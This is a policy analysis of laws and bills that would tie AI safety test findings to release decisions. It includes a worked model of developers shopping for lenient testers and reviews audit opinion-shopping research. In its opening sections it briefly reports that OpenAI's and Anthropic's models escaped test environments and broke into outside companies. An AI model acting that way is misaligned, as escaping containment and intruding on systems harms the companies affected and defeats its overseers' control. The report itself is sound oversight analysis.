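# Binding Consequences for AI Safety Test Findings: Lenient Testers, Restricted Access and Vaguer Reports

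## What it means for a test finding to bind a developer

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. American legislators usually define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or might escape its developer's control, so developers test for dangerous abilities before a release. Many also let outside evaluators do some of the testing. Well-known evaluators include METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio.

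A tester may give the model tasks that only a dangerous model could complete, try to break the safeguards around it, or read internal records and interview staff to learn whether the company follows its own safety rules. Some testers also investigate accidents. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that METR investigated the incident.

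Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely decide what AI safety tests cover, who runs them, who pays and what the public learns. The developer is then usually free to release the model whatever the tester found. Several recent laws and bills would limit that freedom slightly, and some people want to limit it much more.

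### Test, finding, decision and rule

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test might be two hundred laboratory questions, with virologists grading the answers. The finding is what the tester concludes and reports, perhaps that the model gives expert-level help that nobody could get from public sources. The developer then decides whether to release the model, delay it, or release it with a filter on biology questions. There may or may not be a rule connecting the finding to the decision, such as "If the tester finds expert-level help, the developer will not release the model until a filter blocks that help."

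A binding link is a law, contract or company rule that obliges a developer to act on a stated finding. Without one, the tester's report is only information, which the developer can weigh against a rival's launch date.

People often conflate the four, as when they call for "mandatory testing" but mean that dangerous models should be kept off the market. A law can require testing without restricting the decision to release a model. It can also contain a strict rule that never applies because it is triggered only by wording that testers never use.

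### Degrees of consequence

The weakest arrangement is private advice, where the tester tells only the client. California's SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), leaves room for this. The law sets up a scheme for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. Each IVO must send the state a yearly report on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include any particular model's results.

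Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), a large developer must publish its auditor's report on its website within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. A bad report could embarrass the company or frighten its customers, but the requirement is not a binding link, because the developer only has to publish the report, whatever the auditor concluded.

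A duty to respond binds a developer only weakly, because the obligation is to answer the finding in writing. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give a developer 14 days after an IVO's report to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about each recommended correction. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough, and the developer would have to send the opinion to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the original report.

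Review by a regulator that can stop a release is stronger still. Under the same bill, an IVO that determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model, or decline to act.

An automatic bar takes effect without an official deciding to impose it. In many American states, for example, the owner of a car that fails its emissions test cannot renew the registration until the car passes. None of the AI laws and bills described here attaches such a bar to a tester's finding. Illinois will have an automatic bar from January 2027, when no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement covers matters like ownership and contact details, so a developer with a very bad audit can still file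 it.

Each step up this scale raises what an adverse finding costs the developer, and so what the developer would gain by preventing one.

### The law as of October 2026

Two of the American measures are statutes, one is a bill, and the fourth is a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, circulated in Congress in October 2026. The draft was confidential until Politico obtained it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays its main terms.

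| Measure | Status | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Does an adverse finding by itself restrict a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; yearly audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer may, but not according to the result | No |
| California SB 813 | Law; designation rules due by January 2028 | Any company that wants an assessment | The assessed company may, at market rates and not according to the result | No |
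| FRONTIER Act | House bill, in committee in September 2026 | The developer, from among licensed IVOs | Not stated for IVOs | No; the Commerce Secretary may order a halt |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated October 2026; Anthropic promised revisions | Not reported; evaluators register with the Commerce Department | The developer may, but not according to the result | No; the government may block a model in narrow cases |

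As the last column shows, under any of these four a developer could lawfully release a model the day after a tester filed the worst possible report, unless a government official intervened.

Illinois has gone furthest among the states. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state as the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, and neither company nor auditor may hold a financial interest in the other. Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework and the Act's other requirements, so a company with an undemanding framework could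 get a clean audit report while releasing a dangerous model. The audit is also annual, and a developer may release several models in a year. Under the Act, the state's emergency agency and Attorney General receive the report only in redacted form.

California's SB 813 states explicitly that nobody has to hire an IVO, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a voluntary framework. The bill's only consequence for developers arises in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The provision does not mention the audit's result.

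The FRONTIER Act is much more ambitious. The first of its two layers is a yearly compliance audit similar to the Illinois one. The second applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. They would have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, a harder question than whether they followed their own document. The IVO would report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The bill defines adequate as mitigation good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No one can currently measure either the benefits or the risk, so two honest IVOs could disagree about the same evidence, and a developer would have reason to care which one it hired.

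The bill leaves partly unsettled what happens after an adverse report. It lists fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to retain an IVO, give it access or answer its report, but none for rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer that replied within 14 days declining every recommendation would arguably have complied, though the Commerce Department would soon receive the IVO's opinion of that reply. The bill also tells the department to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could require developers to act on an IVO's findings or leave things as they are. The IVO is under some pressure too, because it would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not make.

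LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the bill as still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The bill would also override state laws on AI auditing, according to BillTrack50, so the Illinois audit might never begin if the bill passed.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) also reports that, under Anthropic's draft, officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only when there was a foreseeable and imminent risk that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who find such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

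That resembles the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, and the casualty and damage figures are the same, but the wording differs in a way that could matter a great deal. The House bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself defined as only a foreseeable and material *risk* of disaster. On a literal reading, a danger that exists today would qualify even if the disaster were years off, though a court might well read it more narrowly. The bill also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as models that a company uses only internally.

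Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft followed proposals the company had been making since June. Those proposals, in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, included giving governments legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Within days of the leak, the company said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

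Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to appoint qualified independent evaluators for models that pose systemic risk, with exceptions, such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The developer therefore picks the evaluator and decides whether the risks are acceptable, and an outsider's adverse finding is one input to that decision. Separately, the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

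In September, the White House was relying on a voluntary framework. Curi quotes a White House official who told developers worried about their own models that they have "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them. According to Semafor, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, were preparing a bill on catastrophic risk that month. A headline in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026), citing the newsletter Punchbowl, attributed the bill's delay to disagreements with Anthropic.

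### How a developer can bind itself

A developer's own framework, as well as a law, can make a test finding binding. If the framework says "we will not release a model that an external tester finds capable of X", such a finding automatically bars release. The Illinois Act gives that commitment legal force, because from 2028 a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed lists breaking one's own framework among the violations that carry a fine. The signed law caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that, and only the Attorney General can sue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

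This route has two weaknesses. The fine is small, since $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company the Act covers, and the developer can rewrite its own promise. Illinois requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties and how it reviews risk assessments when deciding on a release, but it doesn't require any particular finding to block the release. A developer that expected an unfavourable test result could weaken its promise, release the model, and publish the new text with a justification up to 30 days after the change. The FRONTIER Act would be stricter on both points. Each day of a violation would count as a separate violation, a court could order the company to comply, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the contents of frameworks.

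Contracts could also make a test finding binding. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect IVO assessments to make insurance against catastrophic AI risk possible. If an insurer covered only models with a favourable assessment, an adverse one would have a serious consequence, denial of coverage, without any statute requiring it.

### The fear and the complaint

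Attaching binding consequences to test findings worries people because the developer usually helps produce the findings. A developer with a launch at stake might hire the tester least likely to report a failure. It might also deny the tester access to evidence that would reveal a failure, or press for a report worded so vaguely that the obligation never takes effect.

The opposing complaint is that findings change very little if nobody has to act on them. Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, and Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, point out that developers now decide for themselves which failures matter. Their example is Anthropic, which went back through its records after OpenAI's disclosure and discovered that its own models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. They credit Anthropic for choosing to tell the public,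 but no independent institution could have required it to. Henry Papadatos, who directs the AI safety group SaferAI, similarly told Curi that companies' voluntary transparency is good but depends on their goodwill, which he does not think is enough.

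## How consequences change the choice of tester: a worked model

Binding consequences could make test findings less reliable and still keep a larger number of dangerous models off the market. They could also do more harm than good. The result depends on how much worse testing becomes once developers shop for testers, and on how often developers would have acted on a bad result without being required to. The calculation below uses illustrative figures for both, not measurements of real testers.

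### Two testers and a hundred models

Suppose developers have 100 AI models ready for release, of which 20 are unsafe, and nobody knows which 20. Each developer hires one of two external testers. The strict tester fails 90 per cent of the unsafe models it examines and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The lenient tester fails 50 per cent of the unsafe models and 2 per cent of the safe ones.

If every developer hires the strict tester, 18 unsafe models and 8 safe ones fail, so a developer faces a 26 per cent chance of an adverse finding. Of the 74 models that pass, 2 are unsafe, or 2.7 per cent. If every developer hires the lenient tester, 10 unsafe models and an average of 1.6 safe ones fail. The chance of an adverse finding drops to 11.6 per cent, but 10 of the 88.4 models that pass are unsafe, or 11.3 per cent. The lenient tester therefore gives five times as many false passes, meaning favourable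 findings on models that do not meet the standard.

A pass from the lenient tester still has some value. An untested model picked at random has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe, and a pass nearly halves that. An honest tester could be lenient because it runs easier tests or requires stronger evidence before it reports a failure. A developer could even reasonably defend choosing the lenient tester, since the strict one wrongly fails five times as many safe models.

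### When the lenient tester becomes worth hiring

Suppose a developer loses 5 units of credibility with customers, staff and officials by hiring the lenient tester, measured on the same scale as its other losses. Hiring that tester also lowers the chance of an adverse finding by 14.4 percentage points. If an adverse finding means a loss of C units, the lenient tester reduces the developer's losses from adverse findings by 0.144 × C on average. This reduction exceeds the 5 units of lost credibility when C is greater than 5/0.144, or about 35.

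A binding link can push the cost past that point. Suppose holding a model back costs the developer 100 units, and without a binding link it heeds 30 per cent of adverse findings. Leaving embarrassment aside, an adverse finding then costs it 30 units on average, and the developer stays with the strict tester. If a law makes every adverse finding binding, the cost rises to 100, and the developer can save 14.4 units by spending 5. It then has good reason to go opinion shopping, which means choosing or changing an examiner to get a more favourable verdict. Researchers have measured this practice among companies and their auditors.

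The example has so far assumed that the developer knows no more about its model than anyone else. Suppose instead that it knows whether the model is safe. A developer with an unsafe model would cut its chance of failing from 90 to 50 per cent by switching to the lenient tester, so it would switch once an adverse finding cost more than 12.5 units. One with a safe model would cut its chance only from 10 to 2 per cent, so it would switch only above 62.5 units. Between those figures only developers with unsafe models would hire the lenient tester, and an outsider could read that choice as a warning, which would surely raise the credibility cost above 5. Above 62.5 units every developer would switch and the choice would no longer be a warning, so outsiders can learn less from it under a very heavy consequence than under a moderate one.

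### Worse information, fewer unsafe releases

Signal quality is how much people can learn about a model from a verdict, and the outcome is which models get released. A binding link can worsen one while improving the other, as the four combinations show.

| Arrangement | Unsafe models released | Of those, released with a pass | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tester, developers heed 30% of adverse findings | 14.6 | 2 | 2.4 |
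| Lenient tester, developers heed 30% | 17 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Lenient tester, findings bind | 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| Strict tester, findings bind | 2 | 2 | 8 |

With strict tests that bind nobody, developers act on 30 per cent of the 18 correct failures, so they hold back 5.4 unsafe models and release the other 14.6. If findings bind and every developer responds by shopping for a lenient tester, that tester catches only 10 unsafe models, but developers have to hold back all 10. The binding tests therefore prevent more unsafe releases even though they are much worse, and they also hold back fewer safe models.

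Strict binding tests would be better than either, with 2 unsafe releases, though they would hold back 8 safe models. Compared with lenient binding tests, they would prevent 8 more unsafe releases but hold back 6.4 more safe models. That trade is worthwhile if an unsafe release does at least 0.8 times as much harm as holding back a safe model, which is plainly true for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

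Making findings binding leads to more unsafe releases if developers would voluntarily heed enough of the strict tester's findings. When they heed a share h, they release 20 − 18h unsafe models, against 10 when findings are binding and every developer goes to the lenient tester. The two are equal when h is 10/18, or about 56 per cent. This break-even share is the lenient tester's detection rate divided by the strict tester's (0.5/0.9), so it falls as the lenient tester gets worse. If the lenient tester caught only 20 per cent of unsafe models, the break-even share would be about 22 per cent.

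However, a developer that heeds most adverse findings already bears the cost of most of them. If a delay costs 100 units and the developer voluntarily heeds 60 per cent of findings, an adverse finding costs it 60 units on average. That is well above 35, so it would have hired the lenient tester even without the law. In that case, 14 unsafe models go out without the law and 10 with it. The law can backfire in this example only if a delay costs between 35 and 62.5 units. At a lower cost, the law would not cause shopping, and at a higher cost, a developer above the break-even would already be shopping. This range is fairly narrow, but it would be wider if developers heeded findings mainly when a delay cost little, which seems likely.

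The third column of the table matters to anyone who reads test reports. Under strict non-binding tests, 12.6 of the 14.6 unsafe releases carry an adverse finding, and if the reports are public, a hospital or a bank can refuse to use those models. Under lenient binding tests, all 10 unsafe releases have passed. A warning is very useful to a customer that would itself bear the harm, but it does very little for the victims of an attack that another user carries out with the model's help. Laws on catastrophic risk are mostly about those victims.

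### What makes a tester lenient

The example assumes that a lenient tester exists and doesn't explain why the tester is lenient. Economists have asked the same question about auditors, usually starting from DeAngelo (1981), *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*. Simunic and Stein (1986) explain and criticise DeAngelo's argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*.

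DeAngelo assumes that auditing a company costs less after the first year, because the auditor has learned how the business works. Auditors competing for a new client pass those future savings on to the client in their first-year bids, so the winner's first fee is below its cost, which is called low-balling. The auditor recovers this loss through later fees that exceed its costs, but only if the client stays. Threatening to leave therefore gives the client leverage over the audit report.

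An auditor's other clients discourage it from bending a report, because they may leave if they find out. DeAngelo compares the income from them to a bond that the auditor forfeits if it cheats, and she concludes that large audit firms will be more independent than small ones. Suppose an auditor earns the same surplus from every client, and a bent report has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered and driving all the other clients away. Bending the report saves one client's surplus but loses, on average, a tenth of the surplus from the others, so it is profitable for an auditor with fewer than ten other clients. Having many clients is a reliable deterrent only if they are of similar size. If one client supplied half the auditor's surplus, bending a report for that client would be profitable however many small clients supplied the rest.

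Simunic and Stein object that nobody had shown the learning effect to be significant in practice. They also find a gap in DeAngelo's second paper, *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), which broadened the definition of audit quality to the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in a client's accounts and report it. Having a lot to lose gives an auditor a clear reason to report a breach, but Simunic and Stein find its connection with discovering one very vague.

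The same distinction applies to the lenient tester. A tester that fails 50 per cent of unsafe models might find half of the problems and report them all, or find 90 per cent and report five in every nine. Changing how testers are paid could fix the reporting, but a tester that can't find the problems needs better methods or better access to the model.

Some later work suggests that dependence on a client's fees is less harmful than it sounds. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) reports that, among companies in possible financial distress, larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning of substantial doubt that the company will survive the coming period. If auditors mainly feared losing big fees, larger clients should have been less likely to receive one. The paper attributes the pattern to auditors protecting their reputations. Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling,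 legal liability and auditor independence*, modelled an owner, a manager and an auditor who might take a side payment from the manager to misreport. In their model, low-balling combined with legal liability for the auditor is efficient. That result depends heavily on liability, so it would not carry over to testers whom nobody can sue.

### Selling a pass

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to default, are paid by the borrowers they rate. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model an agency that posts a fee, receives an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good or bad, and proposes a rating. The issuer (the company selling the investment) pays only if it chooses to have the rating published, and it never buys a bad rating. Some investors understand this arrangement, while others are "trusting" and take ratings at face value. If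 the agency rates an investment as good despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, the agency loses its future profits.

The agency inflates the rating whenever the fee is larger than the loss of reputation it expects. That loss is the value of its reputation, times the chance that an investment with a bad signal is bad, times the chance that a bad investment defaults. Suppose the reputation is worth 100, the signal is right 80 per cent of the time, and a quarter of bad investments default. The expected loss is then 20, and a fee of 21 buys a good rating. If only one bad investment in twenty defaults, a fee of 5 is enough. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect more inflated ratings in booms, when defaults are rare and more investors are trusting. Similarly, an unsafe AI model might go years without causing a disaster that exposed its tester, so concern for reputation might not restrain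 the tester much.

In the worked example, a binding link only leads developers to choose the lenient tester. If Bolton and colleagues are right about what drives leniency, it could also make testers more lenient, because developers would pay more for a pass that spares them a costly delay. Bans on result-dependent fees in Illinois, California and Anthropic's draft prevent developers from paying directly for a pass, but a developer could still reward a tester with next year's contract, which is the leverage DeAngelo described. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their analysis, since repeated dealings between an issuer and a rating agency could bring back the incentive to inflate ratings even where the issuer pays in advance.

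The inflation result depends on trusting investors, because sophisticated ones see through an inflated rating and refuse to pay extra for it. Bolton and colleagues suggest that regulation can produce trust by forcing fund managers to buy only investments with good ratings. A binding link could have the same effect. If a law allowed the release of any model that a recognised tester had passed, a lenient pass would have the same legal force as a strict one, even if every expert knew the difference. The developer would still lose some credibility with customers, but it could launch even if nobody believed the verdict. The 5 units in the worked example may therefore shrink just as an adverse finding becomes more damaging. Halving them to 2.5 would lower the tipping point from 35 to about 17.

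### Shopping when every tester is honest

Developers can get lenient results without a lenient tester. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) assumed that each rating agency gives an unbiased forecast of an asset's value but that issuers can shop for ratings. An issuer that collects several forecasts and publishes the highest will, on average, publish one that is too high, and the error grows as the forecasts differ more.

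With the strict tester's 90 per cent detection rate, 2 of the 20 unsafe models pass one test. If each developer hires two such testers, who make independent mistakes, and shows only the better verdict, 3.8 unsafe models pass on average. If the models are harder to assess, so that an honest tester catches only 70 per cent of the unsafe ones, 6 pass with one tester and an average of 10.2 pass with the better of two verdicts. That is slightly worse than the result with the lenient tester, even though nobody has lowered a standard or distorted a report.

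Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why an upward bias in ratings appeared only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, even though issuers had paid for their own ratings since the 1970s. They argued that assets had become more complex, so honest ratings differed more and shopping for a rating became worthwhile. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities is at least as uncertain as rating a mortgage bond, so two competent testers could easily disagree.

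Bolton and colleagues reach a related result about competition. In their model, two honest agencies produce a worse outcome than one, because the issuer has more chances to drop a bad rating and use a good one to sell to trusting investors. Two honest agencies still do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. Under the best arrangement in the model, issuers pay before they see the rating, and every rating they commission is published. Paying in advance removes the agency's reason to inflate, and compulsory publication stops the issuer from hiding bad ratings. Bolton and colleagues add that an agency paid in advance might stop working hard, so someone would have to oversee its methods.

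### Changing testers for a good reason

Dye (1991), in *Informationally Motivated Auditor Replacement*, modelled how companies replace auditors when outsiders draw conclusions from the replacement. If the company and the auditor have the same information, and the accounts can convey it, then under quite general conditions the company never changes auditor. If the company knows more than the auditor, and the accounts reflect only what the auditor knows, replacement becomes more likely the better the company's own information is and the worse the auditor's. Companies that dismiss an auditor in this model therefore disproportionately have good news that the auditor has missed. Dye also disagrees with DeAngelo about low-balling, attributing it to its effect on what auditors attest to rather than to the lower cost of repeat audits.

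In the worked example, 8 of the strict tester's 26 adverse findings are mistakes. A developer that knows the finding against its model is mistaken has good reason to want another opinion, and developers often do know more about their models than an outside tester can learn in a few weeks. But the developers of the other 18 models will ask for another opinion too, and an official can't tell which findings are mistaken.

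The outcome of an appeal depends on who gives the second opinion. Suppose findings are binding, a pass on appeal settles the matter, and the two testers make mistakes independently. An equally strict second tester clears 7.2 of the 8 safe models that failed the first test and 1.8 of the 18 unsafe ones. Developers then release 3.8 unsafe models in total and hold back fewer than one safe model instead of 8. If the lenient tester gives the second opinion, it clears almost all of the safe models but also 9 of the unsafe ones, and developers release 11 unsafe models in total. A rule against changing testers would prevent this, but developers would have to hold back all 8 safe models permanently.

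### What the example leaves out

The figures above assume that all developers switch to the lenient tester. If a binding link sent only half of them there, 6 unsafe models would be released instead of 10, and developers would have to heed 78 per cent of strict non-binding findings to match that. The figures also assume a fixed total of 20 unsafe models. A developer facing a binding test might make its model safer beforehand, or repair a failed model and release it later, which would make binding work better than the table shows. On the other hand, developers probably heed the most alarming findings first, so acting on 30 per cent of findings may prevent more than 30 per cent of the harm. The lenient tester may catch the blatant dangers and miss the subtle ones.

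The detection rates are also fixed, which is probably the least realistic assumption. A developer that keeps the strict tester can still withhold evidence from it or bargain over the wording of its report. If that cut the share of unsafe models the strict tester failed from 90 to 50 per cent, 10 unsafe models would be released under a binding rule, the same number as if every developer had hired the lenient tester. But the developer would not lose the 5 units of credibility, because it could still name the strict tester in its launch announcement.

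## How companies shop for favourable audit opinions

The worked example assumed that developers would look for a lenient tester once an adverse finding did them enough harm. Accounting researchers have spent more than forty years studying whether companies do this with their auditors. An auditor's opinion is either clean or modified, meaning that it carries a reservation or warning. In American data from the late 1990s, most modified opinions were going-concern opinions. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2014) note in *Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* that such an opinion can bring a falling share price, a lower credit rating and difficulty in raising money. Managers therefore have good reason to avoid one, and they can usually replace the auditor before the next report.

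### Comparing opinions before and after a change

The obvious test for opinion shopping is whether companies that change auditors after a modified opinion get a clean one from the new auditor. In a random sample of companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies changed auditors more often after a qualified opinion, one type of modified opinion. However, they did not systematically move to audit firms with a history of issuing fewer qualified opinions, and those that changed did not tend to receive more clean opinions afterwards. Krishnan (1994) reached a similar conclusion in another American study, as did *A note on audit qualifications and switches* (1992) for Hong Kong companies between 1981 and 1988. According to Choi and colleagues, Smith (1986) examined 139 auditor changes that followed a modified opinion and suspected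 shopping in only five.

These comparisons can miss successful shopping, even though their results seemed to mean that companies either weren't shopping or weren't succeeding. Last year's opinion is a poor guide to what the old auditor would have written this year. Suppose a company is running out of money. Its auditor gave it a clean opinion last year but would issue a going-concern opinion this year, so the company hires a more lenient auditor and gets another clean opinion. The shopping has worked, but the comparison shows only two clean opinions in a row.

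The error can also go the other way. A company might receive a going-concern opinion, recover, and then change auditors to save money. The new auditor gives it a clean opinion, as the old one would have, so comparing the opinions before and after the change shows an improvement that the change did not cause.

The early studies also looked only at companies that had changed auditors. A company that stays with its auditor because every alternative looks stricter is also shopping for a favourable opinion, but these studies leave it out.

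### Estimating the opinion a company did not get

Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, found a way to estimate the missing opinion, using a "what if" approach that Teoh had proposed in 1992. The first step is a statistical model of audit opinions, which covers companies that kept their auditors as well as companies that changed. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, later applied the method to the United States with this model:

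M = γ0 + γ1L + γ2X + γ3D + γ4(D × L) + γ5(D × X)

M stands for a modified opinion this year and L for a modified opinion last year. X is a set of facts about the company, such as its profits, debts and size. D is 1 if the company has a new auditor and 0 if it has kept the old one, so the last three terms measure any difference between how new auditors and incumbents behave. The model is a probit, in which the right-hand side adds up to a score, which the bell curve converts into the probability of a modified opinion. A score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance, and a score of −1.65 means 5 per cent.

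The second step is to calculate each company's probability twice, with D set to 0 and then to 1, whatever the company actually did. Lennox's American estimates were 0.17 for γ3 and −0.85 for γ4. Ignoring the γ5 terms, a new auditor adds 0.17 to the score of a company that had a clean opinion last year and subtracts 0.68 from the score of a company that had a modified one.

Harlow, an invented toolmaker, received a going-concern opinion last year and is still short of cash. If its score with the old auditor is 0.30, it has a 62 per cent chance of another modified opinion. With a new auditor, the score falls to −0.38 and the chance to 35 per cent, so switching would cut Harlow's risk by 27 percentage points. A healthy competitor with a clean opinion last year might have a score of −1.70, which gives it a 4.5 per cent chance of a modified opinion with its old auditor. A new auditor would raise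 that chance to 6.3 per cent, so the competitor would do better to stay.

The third step tests whether companies act on these differences, using a second probit:

D = θ0 + θ1(P0 − P1) + θ2Z

P0 is the probability of a modified opinion if the company keeps its old auditor, and P1 is the probability if it hires a new one. Z covers other influences on dismissals, such as the company's size and whether it is growing or shrinking fast. If companies ignore these probabilities when deciding whether to dismiss their auditors, θ1 should be about zero. If θ1 is positive, companies in Harlow's position dismiss their auditors more often than similar companies with nothing to gain from switching, and Lennox treats this as evidence of successful opinion shopping.

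### Britain and America before 2002

Lennox first used the method on British companies from 1988 to 1994. The difference in odds was a highly significant predictor of which companies changed auditors, and companies would have received modified opinions more often if they had made the opposite choices about changing auditors. When he excluded companies that had kept their auditors, as the early studies did, he no longer found evidence of shopping.

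Shopping for an audit opinion was relatively easy in Britain, because a company did not have to notify the London Stock Exchange when it changed auditors. An American company had to promptly file a public notice disclosing any disagreement with the old auditor and any modified opinion in the previous two years. The departing auditor had to notify the SEC separately.

Lennox nevertheless found opinion shopping in the United States. His sample for 1996 to 1998 contained 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which a company dismissed it. His estimate of θ1 was 1.77, more than six times its standard error. He attributed 142 of the dismissals, or 17 per cent, to opinion shopping. On average, these 142 companies cut their chance of a modified opinion by 18 percentage points, while the other 686 raised theirs by 1.7 points. The average reduction across all 828 was less than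 2 points, so it's not surprising that studies that lumped all auditor changes together found nothing.

Companies dismissed their auditors in about 4.3 per cent of cases. A θ1 of 1.77 means that, for a company with that average chance, an 18-point improvement in the odds raises the chance of a dismissal to about 8 per cent. Companies with a lot to gain were therefore roughly twice as likely to change auditors, but more than nine in ten of them still kept theirs that year.

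In the worked example, the lenient tester cut a developer's chance of an adverse finding by a similar amount, 14.4 percentage points, and every developer switched. If developers behaved like these companies, only a small minority would switch in any one year. But a modified opinion does not stop a company from trading, so its managers have less at stake than a developer whose release depends on the verdict.

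The 17 per cent figure is less reliable than the test behind it. Lennox attributes a dismissal to shopping whenever the model predicts that a new auditor would be more likely to give the company a favourable opinion, but some of these companies must have changed auditors for other reasons. If, say, 8 per cent of all companies stood to gain from a change, about 66 of the 828 dismissals would count as shopping even if no manager chose a new auditor with the opinion in mind. The 18-point gain also results partly from this method of classification, because the group includes only companies whose predicted odds improved.

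Lennox did look for other motives. In 163 cases the company gave a reason for the dismissal, most often the need for lower fees. Leaving these cases out reduced θ1 only slightly, to 1.67.

The timing of the dismissals also suggests that some managers were considering the audit opinion when they dismissed the auditor. Shopping dismissals came an average of 49 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 105 days for other dismissals. Later in the year, a manager has a better idea of what the old auditor will write, and a new auditor has less time to find problems.

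Directors also seem to have suspected shopping. Audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit at many companies, approved 65 per cent of ordinary auditor dismissals but only 38 per cent of those that Lennox attributed to shopping. When a committee disapproved of a shopping dismissal, its independent members were more likely to leave the committee. They may have resigned because they wanted no part in it, or managers may have pushed them out.

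### Going-concern opinions after Enron

After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which made independent audit committees responsible for hiring auditors and created a board to oversee audit firms. Choi and colleagues tested whether opinion shopping continued after the Act. They used 30,333 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 2004 onwards, including 2,524 in which a company changed auditors. They found that companies still tended to change auditors when a new one was less likely to issue a going-concern opinion.

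In the following year, companies that had changed auditors to improve their odds of a favourable opinion were more likely to have to correct their published accounts than companies that had stayed or had changed for other reasons. More of their reported profit also depended on unusual accounting judgements, and they paid their new auditors higher fees.

Choi and colleagues use the fees to separate two motives. A company might think its auditor is too pessimistic and look for one with a different view, or it might want an auditor that will give in to pressure. They argue that an auditor that honestly disagreed with its predecessor would have no reason to charge extra, while one that was compromising its independence would. The fees are suggestive, but the errors in later accounts are better evidence, because an honest auditor might also charge more for a troubled client, where the work is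 harder and the risk of a lawsuit is greater.

The published version of the study concentrates on about 3,560 financially distressed companies over nine years. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) reports that an estimated 57 per cent of the companies shopped, and that 16 per cent of the shoppers received going-concern opinions, compared with 28 per cent of the non-shoppers. Among the 142 companies in the sample that filed for bankruptcy, 45 per cent of the shoppers had received a clean opinion, compared with 19 per cent of the non-shoppers.

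Most of the 57 per cent must be companies that kept their auditors. A company counts as a shopper in the study if it made whichever choice, keeping or changing its auditor, had the better odds of a favourable opinion, and in the working paper only about 8 per cent of company-years involved a change. A company that had a clean opinion last year and never considered changing its auditor could easily count as a shopper.

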